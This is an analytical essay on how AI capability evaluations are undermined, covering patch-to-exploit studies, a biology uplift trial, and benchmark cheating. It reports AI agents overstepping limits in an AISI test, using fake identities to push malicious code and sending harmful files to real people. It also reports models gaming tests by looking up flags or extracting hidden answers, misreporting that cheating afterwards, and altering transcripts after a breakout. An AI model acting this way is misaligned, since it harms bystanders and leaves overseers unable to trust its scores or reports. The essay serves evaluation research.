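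Xiao and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The best model exploited fewer than half of the Windows flaws, and the bill came to $15,700. Specialists had built the harness, and nobody without expertise took part. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that a real attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

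### The same threat with a model anyone can download

By the autumn the mismatch over the model had largely disappeared. In August 2026 the company Z.ai released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But when Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox, it similarly found that no provider's safeguards blocked the attack, although Epoch did describe the task as a security exercise.

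*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch study, in which the team set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, they built an offline environment containing only information available when that version came out. This blocked later write-ups of the flaws but left the model much more to work with than a single code change.

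GLM 5.3 also had to do more of the work itself. KIberblick explains that it received one instruction, to look for fixes that weren't yet in the current release, and then chose the flaws and planned the attack without further help. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opened the page. This required a complete attack on a whole browser, whereas the other test covered only the JavaScript engine.

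The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after the team spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

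Six successes out of six are weaker evidence about published fixes than they appear. On the most recent versions, the fix alone was not enough, and the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered this flaw in every attempt. Those attacks therefore tested both exploiting a known flaw and finding an unknown one. They also weren't independent, since they all relied on the same extra flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect this to make later attacks of the same kind harder.

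The $1,000 figure is closer to the price of repeating an attack with a method that already works than to the price of developing one. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, including preliminary tests and experiments to get the offline environment right. A real attacker has the live web and doesn't need an offline copy of it, but would still need some of the trial and error.

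There is now direct evidence that attackers use fixes in this way. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI tool designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. The tool was on an attacker's server and launched its exploits automatically, according to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026). An evaluator who tests an agent on known flaws but hides the published fixes is therefore testing a weaker attacker than some that already exist.

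### Giving both groups the internet

These studies don't show how much the AI added to what people could do without it. Skilled people were building exploits from published fixes long before language models, usually over several weeks, so for them the AI mainly saves time. A beginner might not have been able to build one, and testing the model by itself can't show whether AI would change that.

An uplift trial can measure how much an AI adds to what people can do with the internet alone. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and set them the same tasks. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the AI. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their success must come from the AI. A published walkthrough can ruin a benchmark but does much less damage here, because both groups can read it.

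In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report on what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only safe materials.

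The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and videos. The team blocked AI tools for them, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

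The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so. The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

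AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test would roughly double the P value. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant on the same one-sided test. That comparison is less reliable, because having the AI may have affected who kept coming.

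Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The team also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the control group.

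Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models didn't substantially increase beginners' success at complex procedures but gave them a modest advantage. The modest advantage is a fair reading of the evidence as a whole. The claim that the increase wasn't substantial is harder to justify, because both intervals reach 2.62, which someone worried about biological weapons would call a substantial increase.

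### How a strong benchmark and a flat trial can both be right

When the trial began, language models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, including questions about why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. The trial's main result doesn't contradict those scores, because the trial tested what a beginner could do with a model's answers rather than how well the model could answer questions.

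Suppose a procedure has four steps. Two depend on knowing what to do, and a beginner without AI has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The other two depend on manual skill, and the beginner has a 30% chance on each. If the steps are independent, the beginner completes all four 3.2% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3). If AI raises the chance to 90% on both knowledge steps but doesn't help with the manual ones, the beginner completes all four 7.3% of the time.

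The model would score very well on a benchmark that tests only the knowledge, and it would indeed have more than doubled the beginner's chance of finishing. But in a trial with 75 people in each group, two or three would succeed without AI and five or six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Something like this may have happened in the real trial. People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues also point out that specialists write the benchmark questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but chose the right ones at about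 the same rate.

Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's confidence in the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that a language model would have helped them.

A benchmark can also underestimate how much a model would help people in a trial. A model that fails specialist questions may still help a beginner by explaining the vocabulary or suggesting which page to read next, and neither would raise its benchmark score.

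### Weak points of the trial

Fewer participants succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected when they planned the trial. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately predicted 12% and 27%. At the low success rates the team observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the AI had no effect.

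How well people use AI matters too. Some participants barely used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of unhealthy cells could have got them better advice. In the cell task, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success, but people may also have used the models more when the task was going badly, which would hide a benefit. A determined attacker could spend much longer than four hours learning to use a model well.

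The models are also out of date. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A trial takes months to run and analyse, and developers release several new models in that time, so uplift trials will usually describe outdated models. An evaluator can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out.

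The comparison group's conditions also become outdated. In 2025 the team could treat internet access without AI as the alternative to using the model, but someone in late 2026 who can't get the newest model can download GLM 5.3. For a decision about releasing a new model, it would make more sense to let the comparison group use the AI that anyone can already get.

Participants couldn't do research outside the sessions, ask questions on forums or work past the eighth week, which made their work harder than a real actor's. But the team also made it easier by supplying an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplifying the DNA task and splitting the procedure into separate exercises, so nobody had to carry one project from start to finish. Success at these tasks is evidence of particular laboratory skills, but Hong and colleagues say it doesn't show whether someone could set up a laboratory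 and complete a whole project.

A trial like this is therefore still subject to the conflict between control and realism that Campbell and Stanley described. It gives people realistic access to information, but the tasks have to be substitutes because no experimenter could ethically use the dangerous material.

### When a realistic test reaches real people

Giving an agent the internet access an attacker would have also lets it affect people outside the test. This happened to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, as its *Incident Report* describes.

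AISI compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent practises attacks, using seven models and 122 runs in total. The agents had open internet access because AISI wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker and because they needed to download tools. The developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks were off. AISI acknowledges that the public doesn't get the models in this form, but it aimed to measure the most they could do.

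Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rate for Mythos 5 isn't a reliable estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent and some of the tasks were faulty.

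In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, because no technical barrier would have stopped the agent.

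AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team was relying on general monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. The agents used a connection that AISI had given them on purpose, unlike the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face the same month, which had broken out of their environment.

The incident also raises doubts about what the test measured. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. A failure in such a run is weak evidence about hacking ability. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so their runs were no longer separate attempts. Anyone who counts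 successes across those runs has to check how much the later agents relied on the earlier one's help.

The people who received the files were real, but AISI can't say when the agents understood this, or whether they thought it was all part of a fictional exercise. If they thought it was fictional, their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would do if they knew the people were real.

AISI may have given the agents more access than the threat model justified. A real attacker has the whole internet, but the agents needed it mainly for tools, which AISI could have supplied through an approved list or a local copy. Epoch's offline environments let GLM 5.3 read what an attacker could read without letting it contact anyone. Real attackers also deceive people, and a safe substitute is much harder to find when the threat includes that. An evaluator could put simulated employees in the practice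 network, but deceiving them would be weaker evidence that an agent could deceive real ones.

AISI already used finer network controls in its other tests and is now building them into its cyber ranges. It will require staff to justify internet access each time, add monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and check that each task has an intended solution. AISI had never told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the open internet in their attacks, because such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well.

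## Rules for the model, transcript review and disclosure

Adding the kind of instruction that AISI left out takes almost no effort. If the actor in the threat model would have web access, the evaluator can leave it on, tell the model what it may not do, check the transcripts for violations and report the results. The agent then keeps everything it legitimately needs, but the score depends on the model obeying the rules or on a reviewer noticing when it doesn't.

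### Telling a model not to cheat

Kouremetis tested how well such instructions work. The 22 models, from seven providers, each attempted the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench three times, with a command line, web search and up to 30 minutes per challenge. The first prompt contained no rule about cheating. In the second, the team told the models to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching online for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. In the third, the team warned them that it was monitoring the evaluation, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure even for a correct flag. Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything under the second prompt, so the team dropped those 23 runs and analysed the other 1,495.

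The study counts two kinds of cheating: searching the web for published solutions or flags, and searching the test environment's own files and settings for the answer. With no rule, models tried one or the other on 33.0% of tasks, and 21 of the 22 models did so at least once. The plain rule reduced this to 18.6% and the severe one to 8.5%. Even then, eight models passed at least one task on which they had cheated. In seven runs under the severe rule, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

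The rules worked much better against web lookups, which fell from 161 tasks to 25, than against searches of the test environment, which went from 15 to 29 and then to 20. Kouremetis suggests that the prompts may redirect some cheating from the web to the test environment. The rise from 15 to 20 is too small to show that, but there is no sign that the rules reduced searches of the test environment.

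Models may also cheat less because the prompt reveals that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, forum user peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often used a shortcut and added one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line didn't forbid anything, but the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate under a stern warning is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. This matters less for a capability score, because the evaluator only needs the model to avoid the shortcut during the test.

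CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up flags on Cybench, or that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. The agents that crashed the CVE-Bench server with a flood of traffic therefore hadn't broken any stated rule. CAISI now puts its rules in labelled blocks, separate from hints, and recommends including only those that the evaluator means to enforce. A model can get a higher score by ignoring a rule that nobody enforces. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs by hand when violations are rare, but an automated judge can mark violations as failures when they are common.

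Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions as a control, because they depend on the tested model obeying them. That is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone, but they are still useful alongside transcript review because they reduce the number of violations the evaluator has to find.

### Why earlier audits found so little

In the runs with no rule, 78 of 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. CAISI's figure for Cybench was 0.3%, and the Meerkat study, a 2026 audit, found 16 cases in 464 passes (3.4%).

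CAISI counts cheated passes as a share of all runs. Counted that way, the 78 cheated passes in the 506 runs without a rule come to 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's figure. CAISI also tested older models, and its agents had to reach the web through a command line or Python, while Kouremetis supplied dedicated search tools.

The studies also define cheating differently. CAISI's 0.3% covers only agents that got the answer online and passed with it. CAISI saw unsuccessful attempts far more often, and every model in its logs tried to guess a flag at least once. The Meerkat study counted passes that came from public walkthroughs or from overwriting tests. Kouremetis also counted searches of the test environment and judged web searches by their intent, so a run still counted as a cheated pass if the agent searched for the name of the competition, found nothing useful and then solved the challenge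 honestly.

Another explanation, from Kouremetis, is that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. This doesn't fit CAISI's Cybench tests, which lacked the rule against looking up solutions. No one has worked out how much each of the other differences matters. Applying CAISI's narrower definition to Kouremetis's transcripts would be a good start, because it would keep the models and tools the same.

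### When clean passes undercount

Kouremetis recommends that evaluators report the solve rate, which counts only passes with no sign of cheating, alongside the pass rate. Without a rule, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%. Kouremetis attributes the whole gap to cheating and says it inflated scores by up to five times. The runs with rules suggest that the inflation was much smaller. The table covers the four models with the largest supposed inflation among those with results under all three prompts. It gives clean passes first and cheated passes second, out of 23 tasks.

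| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 + 8 | 9 + 2 | 7 + 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2 + 5 | 6 + 4 | 4 + 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 + 6 | 10 + 1 | 10 + 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 + 11 | 20 + 0 | 14 + 0 |
| All models except Grok 4.20 | 130 + 75 | 174 + 30 | 173 + 8 |

Without a rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 tasks, 11 of them with signs of cheating. When the team told it not to cheat, it passed 20 and cheated on none. Its pass rate without the rule was therefore a fair estimate of what it could do honestly, while its solve rate, which counts only clean passes, was far too low at 8 out of 23. That solve rate would rank it eighth of the 22 models, but it came first in the runs with the plain rule.

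The same thing happened on a smaller scale across the other models. Excluding Grok 4.20, which has no results for the plain rule, the models passed 42.4% of tasks overall and 26.9% cleanly when given no rule. With the plain rule, the clean pass rate rose to 36.0%. Measured against that higher rate, cheating had inflated the average score by about 6 percentage points rather than 15. Kouremetis takes the increase as a sign that the rule redirected effort into real problem-solving. That is probably right, but it also means that the clean pass rate without a rule was a poor measure of ability, because it counted every task on which a model took a shortcut as one it couldn't do.

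Even the score from runs that followed the rules may be too high. Cybench dates from 2024, so a model can pass a task without breaking any rules by remembering a walkthrough from its training data.

Each entry in the table comes from a single run of each task, so small differences mean very little. To estimate the effect of chance, the team looked at tasks on which a model hadn't cheated under either of two prompts, and found that the result still changed 18.9% of the time. Two runs of the same model could therefore differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. Opus 4.8's drop from 20 to 14 under the severe rule is larger than that, and the stern wording may have led it to avoid some legitimate steps. But with so many models in the study, one of them could show a drop of this size by chance. The total for all models hardly changed.

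Single runs can easily mislead. In an abridged version of the study, Kouremetis reported that the severe prompt had made four models cheat more. The full paper treats those increases as indistinguishable from noise.

An evaluator can learn more from the same budget by running the test several times with one plain rule than by running it once with each of three wordings. The clean passes then come from a model that was trying to solve the task, and the repeats show how much the score varies by chance.

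### Asking the model whether it cheated

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examines cheating in AISI's own cybersecurity tests, which also use hidden flags. It defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. AISI used an AI monitor to read the transcripts and checked the monitor against cases people had found by hand. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as minimums.

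All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates of attempts, successful or not, over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were also in Kouremetis's study, where they tried to cheat on 22% to 57% of tasks without a rule. AISI's tasks came with rules, which may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

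AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't reliably mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Such an answer is poor evidence about whether the model cheated, but it can show the evaluator that a rule was unclear.

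The models' written reasoning was not much more help. It often contained nothing about the cheating, partly because Opus 4.7 sets how much reasoning it writes before each action and seldom wrote any before cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result. It knows of no result it has reported that a model achieved by cheating, though its reviewers could have missed a case.

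### One model, three time horizons

How evaluators count detected cheating can affect a test's result more than anything else in the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

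| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

These treatments correspond to the floor, the formula and the ceiling for a mixed score. The formula's assumption that the affected tasks were no harder or easier than the rest was especially weak here, because leaving them out gave METR no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

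METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Using outside evidence was sensible, but the shared scores are only as reliable as OpenAI's own checks for cheating.

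Rerunning the long tasks with a clearer rule and the known loopholes closed would have been the best way to narrow the range. METR suspects that its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

### How reviewers read transcripts

People can't read every transcript. The runs in Kouremetis's study averaged about 111 messages each and totalled roughly 168,000 messages. Reading a sample is not enough if cheating is rare. If 3% of transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 100 transcripts at random has about a 5% chance of finding no cheating.

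Evaluators therefore use language models to do most of the reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript. Each model also gets the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. It outputs its findings, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can check. CAISI counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating it published.

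Most of these features exist because simpler versions made mistakes. CAISI found that the reviewers struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had passed. They also raised false alarms on hacking challenges, where there are many legitimate ways to reach a flag, until CAISI gave them the official solutions. Clearer rules in the agents' prompts also reduced false alarms. CAISI advises developers to start with reviewers that report too many cases, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases the reviewers miss.

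Kouremetis's team had the opposite problem: its reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked well on short transcripts but overlooked some cheating in those with more than 100 messages. The team added a simple program that searched every transcript for suspicious phrases and commands. The program raised false alarms, because an honest attack on a practice server may end with the same command that a cheating agent uses on its own machine. The AI reviewer then rechecked each transcript on which it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The team didn't measure the AI reviewer's accuracy before the study, so nobody knows how many cases of cheating all four stages missed.

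Even a good reviewer produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the reviewer catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. It will flag about 58 transcripts, of which 8 contain cheating. If the evaluator marks all 58 as failures without checking them, the review distorts the score more than the cheating did.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, particularly if they trust the agent's account of its work. When peralice skimmed runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from those it had described.

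Transcript review also finds problems that make scores too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts and reports problems such as refusals and faulty tools. Some of these are easy to detect. For example, a sample program in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) searches tool outputs for signs that an agent tried to run software that wasn't installed. An evaluator who looks only for cheating will correct only the errors that raise scores.

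### What a transcript can't rule out

A transcript can prove that an agent used an unintended route, for example if it shows the agent downloading a walkthrough and submitting the flag from it. But even if reviewers make no mistakes, they can't rule out an unintended route from the transcript alone.

The security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks and reported cheating on 38 of them, almost all of it by reproducing published fixes from training data. The company points out that no instruction can prevent this. If the model rewords a remembered fix, a reviewer can't tell it from an original one.

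The log may also be incomplete. *Transect* (2026), which presents software for analysing agents' logs, points out that reviewers can inspect only what the source recorded. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At worst, the agent can tamper with the evidence. Angulo and colleagues report that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found altered transcripts.

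Evaluators can avoid some of these limits by making tasks impossible to pass honestly. Kouremetis cites ImpossibleBench, in which researchers altered coding tasks in this way, so any pass proves that the model took a shortcut, whatever the transcript contains. Stricter instructions reduced cheating on the benchmark from over 85% to as little as 1%. The method measures how often a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly, but it doesn't identify which of the model's passes on the original tasks were honest.

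### Reporting what the evaluator checked

Readers can allow for these problems only if they know what the evaluator did. Kouremetis reviewed the model reports of all seven providers in the study. Four of the providers test cybersecurity skills, but none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic checked its software engineering results for Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded runs with cheating, but didn't apply the same check to its cybersecurity tests.

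Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every published score. They also designed an independent audit of existing documents, which shows that evaluators rarely provide the information the form would contain.

| Field | What the evaluator records | Share of documents with a full report |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Separate scores for groups of questions, with the size of each group | 39% |
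| Elicitation budget | The harness and its version, the computing budget, and the number of attempts and how they were combined | 13% |
| Contamination controls | A status for each of the five types of contamination | 0% to 8%, depending on the type |
| Regeneration | Whether others can generate fresh questions by the same procedure | 11% |

For each type of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Evaluators of commercial models usually can't find out what was in the training data, so a yes-or-no form would encourage guessing. An evaluator who enters "unknown" should also say whether nobody outside the developer could know, nobody checked although it was possible, or the information is confidential.

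The acquired type has the strictest rule. The evaluator may enter "controlled" only if every route the system could have used was controlled, and for a breakout from the test environment this requires monitoring from outside. One of the form's worked examples breaks this rule. It marks the acquired type as "controlled" for a genetics benchmark run with the network off and the transcripts reviewed, but without outside monitoring. The entry should be "unknown", and the checking software supplied with the form flags it.

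The audit covered 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. None dealt with all five types. In 21 of the documents, the system could have acquired answers during the test, and only one of those 21 fully reported its controls against this.

The two coders, who had no part in designing the form, often disagreed. Their agreement on the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The zeros overstate the disagreement. On derivative contamination, the coders gave the same code 79% of the time, but they coded almost every document "absent", so chance alone would produce about as much agreement. The disagreement over acquired contamination is more serious because it was often about whether the type applied at all. The coders also had to pick the first capability score in each document, and they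 named the same benchmark in only 25 of 35 cases, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because they were reading about different tests.

A system card may report dozens of tests, and if the audit looks only at the first, it misses a developer's careful explanation of how it blocked leaked answers on the tenth. The audit therefore describes typical practice rather than the best. The finding that no document covered all five types is still reliable, because full reports of any one type were so rare.

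### A checklist for dangerous capabilities

With advice from 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological skills that could help someone cause harm. Its 28 criteria cover, among other things, which threat model the test relates to, what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how well human experts do, and what would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The checklist doesn't cover how the evaluator ruled out memorised or copied answers. Angulo and colleagues' form covers that but not the threat, so a reader would want both.

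In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least in part. None met the other seven. All three reports left out example questions, full details of how the testers prompted the model, and the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong. The three researchers had all helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They settled disagreements by discussion and invited the companies to object before publication.

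One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, which suggests no progress. When the test's creators ran the version they recommend, which requires the model to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader couldn't have known that the easier version might be hiding a difference between the models.

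### Whether disclosure makes a score more valid

Filling in a form doesn't change what a score measures. If an agent copied half its answers, its score is still a poor measure of its ability after the evaluator writes "not controlled" beside it, though readers are less likely to draw the wrong conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the test. Angulo and colleagues likewise say their form doesn't guarantee validity, because evaluators fill it in themselves and outsiders can't verify the entries. A false entry of "controlled" could even make a bad score more credible.

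Forms can also miss unpublished results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposed format, asks evaluators whether they ran tests they didn't report and how they deal with the risk of selective reporting. Honest answers would help, but an evaluator who wants to hide a bad result has a reason not to give them.

Disclosure is more useful when it includes the evidence. The SWE-bench project hosts the transcripts of the systems on its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could read later fixes in a project's history, others could use the transcripts to measure how much this had affected the published results. A disclosure form that listed this risk as "unknown" would have warned readers about the problem but not let them correct the results. METR's three estimates are also useful because readers who disagree with its usual method can see how much the choice of method changes the result.

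Developers have reasons not to publish full transcripts, which can reveal private questions, trade secrets or, for dangerous tasks, instructions that someone could follow. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive details to an independent body, which then confirms in the published report what it saw. How well this works depends on how freely that body can speak. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

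CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. Outsiders could then review those transcripts and compare their findings with the evaluator's. If they found cheating that the evaluator had missed, they could estimate how much it had probably missed in the private ones.
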